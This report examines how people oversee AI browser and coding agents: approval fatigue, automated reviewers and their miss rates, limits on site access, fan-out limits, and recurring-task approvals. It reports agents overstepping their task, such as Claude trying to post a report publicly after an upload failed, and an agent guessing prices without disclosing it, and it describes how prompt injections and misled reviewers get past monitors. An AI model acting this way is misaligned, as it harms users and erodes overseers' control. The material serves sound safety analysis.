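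The user also has to pay attention during the marked stretch. Willison compared watch mode to driver assistance that requires the driver's hands on the wheel. A parent can keep a tab in front while talking on the phone, just as a driver can hold the wheel while distracted. Operator's inactivity check partly addressed this, but a user can move a mouse without reading the page. A more useful alert would tell the parent what to look for, such as "Gemini should open one email from the swimming school and copy the membership number".

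Even short periods of watching require the user to be present. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent offered both watch mode and daily, weekly and monthly tasks. If a task started at seven in the morning and reached a mailbox while the user was asleep, watch mode as OpenAI described it would have paused it until the user came to watch.

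## The view that control should not depend on the user's attention

Some developers want background tasks to be kept safe by measures that work whether or not the user is paying attention, because the user may be asleep when an agent opens a mailbox, or may be busy and click "Allow" without reading the request. Under this approach, software checks each action before it happens, and fixed limits keep the agent away from sites, accounts and actions it does not need.

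### Approval by habit

The best evidence for this view comes from programmers. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research firm, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

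The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own computers. But the command was obviously dangerous, so it should have been easier to catch than a small mistake on a booking form.

People pay more attention to plans than to requests for a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but 3% of requests to approve a single action. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, but they have evidently read it. The figures also support asking users to make fewer, larger decisions, as plan approval does.

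Frequent permission requests can also lead users to turn the protection off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of people had allowed Codex to run every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

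Brave drew on its experience with browser warnings when it designed its agent, which was still in early testing in May 2026. Brave asks users for permission only when a second AI model flags an action as risky, rather than for each website, because repeated requests with little information "train users to ignore warnings".

### Claude's "Automatically approve" mode

Claude in Chrome's "Automatically approve" mode uses software to answer most of the questions that would otherwise go to the user. A parent might use it for a swimming registration.

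1. Claude chooses an action, such as opening the school's form.
2. An automated check reviews the action for dangers such as prompt injection or private data leaving for the wrong place.
3. If the check finds nothing unsafe, Claude carries out the action without asking.
4. If the check blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task, or pauses and asks the parent.
5. If Claude keeps running into blocks, it goes back to asking for permission at each step.

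Anthropic does not say how many blocks it takes in the browser before a task pauses for the user. In Claude Code, the limit is three in a row or 20 in a session. A registration that keeps triggering blocks at night will wait until the parent wakes up, which is safer than letting it continue.

A case from inside Anthropic shows why the fourth step matters. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this, and Claude asked the user what to do next. Claude was only trying too hard to finish the job, and nobody had attacked it.

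The Cowork version of the side panel starts in this mode, but if the user chooses another, the panel keeps it for later sessions. The mode began in Claude Code, where it is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it in March as a research preview. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people will therefore use automated review without having chosen it.

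"Skip all approvals" also lets Claude work without interruptions, but nothing checks its actions automatically. Usually, the parent might notice only that automated review uses more of the plan's allowance. The missing checks would matter if a stranger's review on the school's page contained hidden instructions. Anthropic recommends skipping approvals only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task, which is hard to do on the open web.

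Anthropic's guide is inconsistent about the mode that skips approvals. It describes Claude as never pausing to ask, but also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, including entering potentially sensitive information on a website. A parent using this mode can't be sure that Claude will ask before entering a child's medical details.

Anthropic still relies on the user's attention for some tasks. Even with automated review on, it tells users to "stay close" when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

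### What Chrome and ChatGPT check

Chrome checks each action against the user's goal with a separate Gemini model, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic. The critic runs after the agent has chosen an action and before Chrome carries it out. If the agent tries to send the parent's address to an unrelated site, the critic should veto the action because it does not help with the swimming course. The agent then gets feedback and makes a new plan, and can hand control to the user after repeated failures.

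The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the raw text of web pages. An attacker who hides instructions on a page can therefore mislead the agent but cannot pass instructions directly to the critic. Separate software scans each page for prompt injection. Parker described the design in December 2025, and *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) presented the critic in August as part of auto browse. Neither source gives the critic's error rates.

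The website permissions in ChatGPT's cloud browser cover only which websites it can visit. With "Always ask", the default, the user reviews each request to visit a new website. With "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks the user only if it seems unsafe. "Always allow" permits every website, and OpenAI advises against it. Users can also allow or block particular sites, and these choices override the general setting.

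ChatGPT's "Auto approve" covers much less than Claude's similarly named "Automatically approve". ChatGPT's setting controls whether the agent may enter the swimming school's site, while Claude's mode also covers what the agent does there. In the cloud browser, the protection against a wrong booking is a separate confirmation request, which depends on the user reading it.

### How often automated reviewers are wrong

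Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for automated review, but only for coding agents. The companies ran or commissioned these tests themselves. The table shows how many dangerous actions the reviewers let through.

| Developer and date | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
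| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |

The 17% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which calls it "the honest number" because Claude had really attempted these actions. But 17% of 52 actions is only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

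The rate of wrongly blocked actions matters too, because a reviewer that blocked everything would miss nothing. In 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%. It works in two stages, a quick filter and then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. In a job of 200 harmless actions, the filter alone would block about 17, compared with fewer than one for both stages together. Anthropic accepted the additional misses from the second stage so that Claude could keep working.

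OpenAI's reviewer let through 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. It may have been right about the other 0.9% too, since people who approve by habit will have approved some bad requests.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to everyday use than a staged test, but users chose their own modes and may have used each mode for different work.

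These results may not carry over to browsers. A reviewer can often judge a command that deletes a folder from its text, because the command names the folder, but a click on "Continue" reveals much less about its effect. Anthropic has not described what its reviewer sees when Claude works in Chrome, and its August figures cover only Claude Code. A commissioned test of browser attacks does not show whether the results carry over, because Claude's newest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without the reviewer.

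Programmers often have to choose between an imperfect reviewer and a person who has stopped reading. Anthropic says that someone who carefully checks every action would probably be worse off with the reviewer. A parent handling one registration could easily be that careful, at least on the last page of the form.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

A fixed limit on what an agent can do can greatly reduce the number of actions that need review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where it can change certain files but cannot reach the internet. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate a typical 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. A reviewer examines the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex then finds a safer way in four of those cases and stops to ask the user in the other three.

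A browser agent cannot work in such an area because its job is to use other people's websites. Developers can still restrict which websites it uses, what it does there and whether it is signed in.

For each task, Chrome's design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. For a child's swimming registration, the school's site would be on both lists, while a map might be only on the first. If the school's page contains an advertisement from a site on neither list, Chrome doesn't pass it to the model. Chrome also restricts the web addresses the model can write, because an attacker could get the model to send the child's birth date to the attacker's site by including it in an address.

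Google began with a simpler version that had only the list of sites where the agent can click and type. An AI model decides which sites are relevant, so the limit can fail if that model makes a mistake. A relevant site may also hold far more information than the task needs. If the agent has to find the child's membership number in the parent's email, it gets access to the whole mailbox.

Anthropic uses fixed lists to block Claude in Chrome from adult sites and known sources of pirated content, though it warns that the lists are probably incomplete. Its guides are inconsistent about financial sites. The safety guide says that Claude asks before opening one, while a troubleshooting page lists banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories blocked by default. Companies can set stricter rules, including a list of the only sites Claude may use, which employees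 cannot override.

Anthropic also forbids certain actions in every mode. Besides purchases, new accounts and permanent deletion, these include trading shares, handling sensitive card or identity data, changing system files and following instructions found in emails or web pages. The last ban works only as well as Claude can detect prompt injection. Anthropic does not explain which bans other software enforces and which depend on Claude obeying them.

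Keeping the agent signed out is a firmer limit, because an attacker cannot use a login that the agent does not have. In Atlas, OpenAI's discontinued browser, users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, where it used none of the browser's existing cookies and could not log in to an account without specific approval. Even when signed in, the agent could not download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer.

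Brave's agent still works this way, in a separate browser profile with its own cookies. Brave suggests using it to compare prices, look for discount codes and fill shopping carts. The separation lasts only while the profile stays signed out. Brave keeps the profile's data after the user closes the window, so if a user signs in to an email account there, the agent may still have access to it during the next task.

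### What changed when the cloud browser could sign in

ChatGPT's cloud browser used to have a similar limit. Until shortly before 25 August 2026, OpenAI's documentation stated that the browser would not accept passwords or sign in anywhere, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. It could compare electricity plans on public pages, but it could not open the user's own contract.

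On 25 August, OpenAI added the secure sign-in form and let the login carry over to later tasks. A review model checks the form for signs of phishing before the user types anything. This protects the password but does not control what ChatGPT does in the account afterwards. Notebookcheck points out that the saved cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the two-factor code.

The cloud browser cannot reach the tabs, saved passwords and logins on the user's own device, even if an attacker takes control of the agent. But once the user has signed in to the electricity company's website, a hijacked or mistaken agent could read old bills, change the contact address or try to switch the contract. OpenAI's confirmation requests are meant to stop the agent before important actions such as switching the contract.

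The damage is therefore limited to the accounts the user has signed in to in the cloud browser. Someone who signs in only to the electricity company risks much less than someone who also signs in to email, because email can be used to reset the passwords of other accounts. Users can restore the old limit for one website by deleting its data under "Cloud browser" in ChatGPT's settings.

### Reviewers that share the agent's blind spots

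Critics can object that one AI model is a poor check on another, especially when both come from the same company, as when Gemini reviews Gemini in Chrome or Claude reviews Claude. If both models misunderstand a request in the same way, the reviewer will approve the mistake.

Anthropic's own analysis gives this objection some support. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A browser agent could similarly read "sort out the swimming lessons" as permission to cancel last year's course, and a reviewer that read it the same way would allow the cancellation.

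Developers try to reduce the problem by giving the reviewer different information. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues add that the agent is under pressure to finish the task, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead.

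A reviewer that cannot see the page can miss some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent misreads the Thursday course as the Tuesday one and proposes to "select the Tuesday course". To the reviewer, this would match the parent's request exactly. Google does not specify what information Chrome's critic receives about each action, so it may have enough detail to catch such an error, but the design mainly protects against attacks and actions unrelated to the task.

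Attackers can also target the reviewer. Brave warns that a malicious page could make the agent write a response meant to mislead its checker, even though the checker never sees the page. OpenAI's testers found ways to make its reviewer approve commands it should have refused.

A person may not catch what the reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers who saw those 116 refused only six. A parent who knows that swimming is on Tuesday knows something the testers did not, but can use that knowledge only by looking at the form.

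### The tasks that strict limits rule out

A signed-out agent can compare swimming schools but cannot see whether a child already has a place. Many of the tasks people want to delegate require an account, including the bills and subscriptions that Google's testers gave to auto browse. The MacStories reviewer wanted the cloud browser mainly for the hours they spend on websites that require a login. When OpenAI lifted the restriction, its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) suggested booking an appointment at a motor vehicle office and looking up the cost of an X-ray in an insurance account.

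Supporters of strict limits can reply that an agent may need only a small part of what an account allows. 1Password, a password manager, can fill in a login for Claude without showing Claude the password, once the user approves with a fingerprint or other biometric check. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) announced a similar feature for payments, ChatGPT Wallet, on 13 November. It is for Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, and is available at first to some Pro subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the shop, the items and the total, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent gets a substitute payment credential instead of the real card number.

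Wallet makes purchases possible and keeps the card details safe, but it still relies on the user's attention. Someone can approve a booking with a fingerprint without noticing that the hotel is in the wrong town. A prepaid card with $100 on it would cap the loss even if nobody checked the purchase. Similarly, a parent could use a separate email address for the children's activities, so that an agent looking for a membership number never enters the main mailbox. These arrangements take some effort to set up, and they don't help with a tax account or a medical record, because most people have only one of each.

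## How many tasks one person can supervise

The three views differ in how much of the user's attention a task needs: a few short answers, minutes of watching, or almost nothing. The difference is small for a single swimming registration, but it grows when the same parent also has agents returning a pair of shoes, comparing phone contracts and asking plumbers for quotes.

### A measure from robotics

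Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain it with a robot that drives in the direction its operator chooses until it meets a tree, then stops and waits for a new direction. While it drives, the operator can attend to other robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used this ability to keep working unattended, which they call neglect tolerance, to study how one person could manage a team of robots.

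The usual formula is

fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

The neglect time, *NT*, is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. The interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again. While one machine runs unattended, the operator can help *NT*/*IT* others, for a total of *NT*/*IT* + 1 machines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each browser task runs for 6 minutes before it needs the user's input, and the user spends 1.5 minutes reading the request, looking at the page and answering. Fan-out is then 6/1.5 + 1 = 5.

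Five tasks would keep this user busy all the time, because each takes 1.5 minutes out of every 7.5. Cummings and Mitchell, who study the control of drones, cite research in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The user could run three tasks and stay under that limit, at 60%, but not four. A user who wants at least half the time for other work could run only two.

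The formula also shows how far apart the three views are. If the user has to watch a whole task, *NT* is zero and fan-out is 1, however good the agent is. If software answers four out of five requests, the user has to step in only once every 30 minutes of agent work, and fan-out rises to 21, although few people could say what 21 agents were doing.

### What waiting does to the number

A machine that needs help often has to wait for it. The operator may be busy with another machine, or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the waiting time, *WT*, to the formula:

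fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

If each browser task in the example waits 1.5 minutes before the user attends to it, fan-out falls from 5 to 3, since 6/(1.5 + 1.5) + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operator in an experiment with 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees. Each person supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Operators' failure to realise that a drone needed attention accounted for 63% of waiting time in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting, their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by 36% to 67%.

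The smallest fall, 36%, was in the group with the most automation, where the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. So automation reduced the problem but did not remove it. Only three people tried each level of automation, though, and the percentages may not hold for other people or other work.

The formula counts waiting as time the operator spends. This makes sense for a drone, which can fly into danger while nobody is looking. A browser task that has collected quotes from six plumbers can usually wait an hour without much harm, so a fan-out of 3 may be too cautious. That number is more realistic for a registration form that a website holds open for only ten minutes.

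### Where browser tasks depart from the formula

The formula uses averages, but requests can arrive in bunches. If five tasks reach a payment page at the same moment and each needs 1.5 minutes, the fifth waits six minutes. The drone operators who queued the most had a similar problem. Most of their queueing time came from a few large queues late in the session, when several difficult problems coincided. Starting tasks a few minutes apart helps only a little, because nobody knows exactly when each will need an answer.

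Silent errors are a more serious problem. *NT* should end when the work stops being acceptable, but a user can usually see only when the agent asks a question. If an agent wrongly picks the Thursday course after two minutes and asks its first question after six, the true *NT* is two minutes. Fan-out is then 2/1.5 + 1, or a little over 2, rather than the 5 calculated from six minutes.

Robots have the same weakness. Olsen and Goodrich describe one that heads quickly towards its target while driving into a dead end, so it appears to be doing well until it has to back out. In their experiments, people often spotted such problems before the robot detected them, but they could see where it was going, which someone with a task in a background tab can't do.

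An agent that rarely asks for help therefore has a high calculated fan-out, even if its work is poor. In tests by Mozannar and colleagues, Magentic-UI seldom asked for help, yet almost half of its answers were wrong. Slowness also inflates fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens the time before it needs help without making it more useful.

The time each task takes from the user also varies. Someone with four tasks has to remember what each is for and how far it has got. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort per robot to grow with the number of robots. They also note that robots in a small space run into each other. Two agents that share a shopping cart can get in each other's way similarly.

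### Getting back to one's own work

A drone operator's job is to operate drones, whereas people run tasks in the background so they can do something else. Each request therefore takes time to answer, and the person then needs more time to get back to work.

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer activity of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks, along with their email and chat alerts. The logs covered 2,267 hours of activity. People switched to their email within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts. On average, they spent nine and a half minutes on email and whatever else they opened before returning to any program they had left, then took about 16 more minutes to settle back into the interrupted work. After chat alerts, these two periods were shorter, at about 8 and 11 minutes.

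A few very long absences pull these averages up. After 27% of the interruptions, people took more than two hours to resume what they had been doing. An email also often brings new work, which a question about a swimming course usually doesn't. Participants said they habitually left their work to check email even without an alert, so the alerts may not have caused all the delay.

Laboratory studies give much smaller figures. *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) found that people took 3.8 seconds to make their next move after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between moves without one. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found that people resumed more slowly after longer and more demanding interruptions.

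The delays were seconds in the laboratory and minutes in the office because the studies measured different things. The laboratory figure is the time from the end of the interruption to the first move. In the office, people went from the alert to other messages and programs before they returned, and some then needed a while to work out where they had left off. A confirmation request that shows the course, the day and the price may therefore take little more time than reading it. If the user has to open the tab, scroll through the form and search a mailbox for the membership number, the request can lead to other distractions and take minutes, as the email alerts did.

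Even a little time spent refocusing makes a large difference to the earlier example. If the user needs two minutes to get back into a report after each answer, one task takes 3.5 minutes out of every 7.5, which leaves four for the report. With two tasks that need answers at different times, the user has only 30 seconds left for the report. According to the formula, the same user could supervise five tasks.

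### Three browser tasks at once

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with AI agents, used Magentic-UI to run and supervise three browser tasks at once. They could edit the plans, take over the browser and read a record of each step. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

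| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | The participant believed a log that listed three items when the cart held two |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent most often guessed the child's ticket price when it could not find it |

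These results are for the person and the agent together, after the person had every chance to correct the agent. In the aquarium task, the agent guessed the price six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

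Some participants noticed a warning sign but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the result anyway.

The study had no group that ran one task at a time, so it can't show how many of the errors came from supervising three at once. The aquarium task might have gone badly even for someone who had no other task to supervise. But the study does show that people who can step in at any time may not, even with only three tasks and a researcher in the room. Eight of the 12 participants still wanted to leave such tasks running while they did other things, mainly because the agent was slow.

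Participants found it hard to come back to a task. They liked having screenshots and summaries to catch up with, but most found the record long and repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back".

### Checking a task after it has finished

If people can't follow several tasks as they run, they could instead check each one when it finishes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in two further studies, also with 12 people each. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and a record of its work, and had to decide whether the answer was correct.

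The second study compared three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, they recognised 52%. With a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made, they recognised 65% but took longer. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong line of a price list.

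In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record, linked each item to its evidence, and tested this new record against the ordinary one with 12 new participants. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new one. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary record and 230 seconds with the new one.

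Going by the averages in the paper, the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. Participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new one, they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6), and the researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to this. With 12 people, these differences are uncertain, but nothing suggests that the better display solved the problem.

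These participants also had an easier job than most users. They knew that some answers were wrong, had nothing else to do and could search the web themselves. They still spent almost four minutes on each answer. If an intervention in the fan-out example took four minutes instead of 1.5, one person could supervise 6/4 + 1 = 2.5 tasks, before accounting for any waiting.

A user who notices a problem must also correct it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a separate comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them. This favours using software and fixed limits to prevent harmful actions, since better supervision by the user may come too late or achieve too little.

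### How programmers supervise as they gain experience

Evidence from programming covers far more people. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in Claude Code. According to Blockchain News, about 20% of new users' Claude Code sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among users with 750 previous sessions, the share was over 40%.

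The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in when they see a need, much like supporters of supervision by exception recommend.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it looks, because part of it may reflect a change in how users approve actions. Users who approve everything in advance have to interrupt Claude to stop it, while those who approve each action can just refuse the next one. Experienced users also left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the figures do not show how many mistakes they missed in those turns.

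Anthropic adds that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some people may just have changed the settings to suit their preferences. People who found Claude unreliable may also have quit long before their 750th session. The study appeared in February 2026, a month before Anthropic announced auto mode, so it describes how people supervised Claude before they could leave approvals to a reviewer.

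Agents also worked unattended for longer stretches over the same period. Anthropic reports that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A programmer who starts three 45-minute turns in parallel and leaves until they finish returns to more than two hours of agent work.

Smaller studies suggest how programmers deal with that much material. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* mentions interviews in which 17 developers said they checked samples and relied on rules of thumb. It also mentions an observation of four software engineers, who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the result. The samples are small, but the habits resemble those of the aquarium group.

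Programmers can also run tests on the agent's code, compare it with the previous version and restore that version if necessary. Most browser users can't check or undo an agent's work in these ways, for example when a parent has it complete a swimming registration. So while experience with Claude Code shows that people give agents more freedom over time, it doesn't show that this would be safe for tasks in a browser.

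### What this means for dashboards, notifications and reports

A dashboard that lists every task is useful only if the user sees it at the right time. In the drone experiment, operators lost more time to problems they had not noticed than to queues. The browser should therefore list the tasks that need an answer first, show how long each can still wait, and keep a small indicator of them on the screen while the user works in another program. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people returned sooner to windows that remained mostly visible than to windows hidden behind others. The user's own report should stay visible too, so a request that opens in a corner is better than one that covers the page.

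More elaborate help can make supervision worse. One version of the drone software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones, which led to longer queues. A dashboard that encourages people to keep rearranging their agents could have the same effect.

Grouping requests that can wait saves time. In the earlier example, a person takes 1.5 minutes to answer each question and two minutes to return to work, so five separate questions take 17.5 minutes. Five questions in one notification take 9.5 minutes, because the person returns to work only once. Two participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggested putting the agent's clarifying questions into a single interruption.

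The best time to interrupt a user is usually when they have just finished something. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people were more likely to forget what they were looking for if a chat message arrived early in a search. Advance notice also helps. Hodgetts and Jones found in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006) that people resumed a puzzle faster if they could prepare before the interruption. A notice such as "Three questions, none urgent before 4 p.m." would let the user finish a paragraph before answering, which Iqbal and Horvitz found people try to do anyway.

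The agent should present some requests separately. A place that the school holds for ten minutes will be gone by four o'clock, and a login code may expire even sooner. A person who sees five "Allow" buttons in a row can also easily press them all without reading, since programmers already often approve single requests by habit. The agent could group questions about preferences, such as a choice between two delivery dates, but ask about each payment or message individually.

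A good final report would list the agent's assumptions first. In the aquarium task, "You will save $85" (an invented figure) looks finished, while "I could not find the child's price and used an estimate" shows the user where to look. The report would also distinguish what the agent could not find from what it checked and found to be false, and link each point to its source page. It should use check marks sparingly, at least when the agent is assessing its own work.

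The agent may not tell the user about an assumption that matters, but a separate program could look for it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent made during a long task but didn't report, and point to the evidence. If such software became reliable, the user could check three doubtful choices instead of 60 steps.

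Until then, a sensible limit depends on what the tasks do. One or two tasks that buy, send or register something are probably enough for someone who is also doing other work. Searches can run in larger numbers, because they can wait and a wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. But the user still has to check the answers that matter, and checking ten at almost four minutes each would take more than half an hour.

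## What an approval covers when a task repeats

If a weekly task needs approval on every run, the user has to answer 52 requests a year. Approving the task once, at the start, reduces this to one, but an approval given in March may then cover a purchase the agent makes in May, on a page that has since changed.

### What can change between two runs

Microsoft's examples for Copilot Tasks include "Monitor hotel rates and auto-rebook when the price drops". Suppose a user has booked three nights in Porto for $480, with free cancellation until 10 June. In March, they ask an agent to check the rate every night and rebook if it falls.

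By May, the hotel may have redesigned its website so that the cheapest offer no longer includes free cancellation. A new guest review may contain a prompt injection. A lower price may leave out tax or breakfast. The card in the user's hotel account may have expired, and so may the login. According to Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks*, as it stood in July 2026, Copilot stores sign-in cookies for up to 30 days, and only if the user allows it. The user's plans can change too. If a friend in Porto offers a spare room and the user forgets about the task, the agent will keep looking for a better rate.

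A later run may also use a different model, which can change the risk even if the user's instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) reports that, without further safeguards, prompt injections reaching the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5. With the safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5, but 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

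Permission settings can also change. In early August 2026, Anthropic said that the "Manually approve" mode of Claude in Chrome used plan approval. By the end of the month, Anthropic described plan approval in this mode only for the older side panel. In the Cowork version of the panel, the same mode has no plan, and Claude asks before each action.

Sometimes a company withdraws the whole product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI now directs users to ChatGPT Work but does not explain what happened to the schedules they had set up.

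Two runs of a task can differ even if nothing has changed. Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome*, from late 2025, warned that Claude may handle the same task differently each time if the instructions are ambiguous. "Rebook if it gets cheaper" is ambiguous because it could mean cheaper than the original booking or cheaper than last night's price.

### A price that falls at three in the morning

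One night in May, the rate for the three nights drops to $390 at 3 a.m., and the user gets up at seven. What happens next depends on the rule the agent follows. (All the figures are invented.)

If the agent has to wait for approval, the user sees its question at seven. With a 60% chance that the price lasts until then, waiting saves $54 on average (0.6 × $90). If the offer has gone, the user still has the original room. The agent should check the price again before it books, because the user approved $390 and the price may have changed since.

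If the user has set a limit in advance, say $420, the agent can book at once and save the full $90. It then has to cancel the old booking. If that fails, the user pays for both rooms and is $390 worse off, and the limit does not help because the new booking is within it. With *e* as the chance of this mistake, the average gain from acting at once is

$90 × (1 − *e*) − $390 × *e* = $90 − $480*e*.

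This is more than the $54 from waiting only if *e* is below 7.5%. If the price had a 95% chance of lasting until morning, waiting would save $85.50 on average, and *e* would have to be below about 1%. Whether to let the agent spend money at night therefore depends on how quickly such offers disappear as well as how reliable the agent is.

Besides a maximum price, the user would want to specify the same dates and room type, a total that includes tax, and free cancellation. The agent should confirm the new room before it cancels the old one. It should also rebook only once, because otherwise it could rebook every time the rate fell by a dollar and risk paying twice each time.

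The agent could also choose the room, fill in the guest's details and leave the user to press the final button at seven. The user then sees the price and cancellation terms on the hotel's own page, not in the agent's summary. But a half-finished form usually doesn't lock in the price, so the offer may disappear, as it can while the agent waits for approval. The website may also have ended the session and emptied the form by then.

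It is unclear which rule Copilot Tasks follows. In its February announcement, Microsoft said Copilot was designed to ask for consent before spending money, which suggests that it would wait for approval at each purchase. In July, Microsoft still required approval for purchases but added that Copilot may ask for approvals while the user sets up a recurring task, "so the task can run unattended in the future". An approval given in March could therefore cover a purchase in May.

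Microsoft does not specify whether an approval at setup can cover purchases, how long it lasts or whether the user can set a maximum price. It also tells users to confirm the details before completing a transaction, but a user setting up a task in March cannot confirm the details of an offer that appears in May. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, from August 2026, has the same sentence about setup for the personal version of Copilot Cowork and does not answer these questions either.

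The other companies are more cautious. OpenAI says ChatGPT will ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment in the cloud browser, even on a website the user has already allowed. Claude in Chrome could not finish the hotel task, because Anthropic prohibits purchases in every mode. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises against scheduling purchases, messages or anything else that is hard to undo, which would include the hotel task as Microsoft describes it.

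### Which permissions a scheduled run uses

Claude Cowork has the clearest rule. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, as of November 2026, users whose accounts offer a choice of approval modes can choose one for each scheduled task and change it later. Claude's safety check skips any connector tool the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks the tool as destructive.

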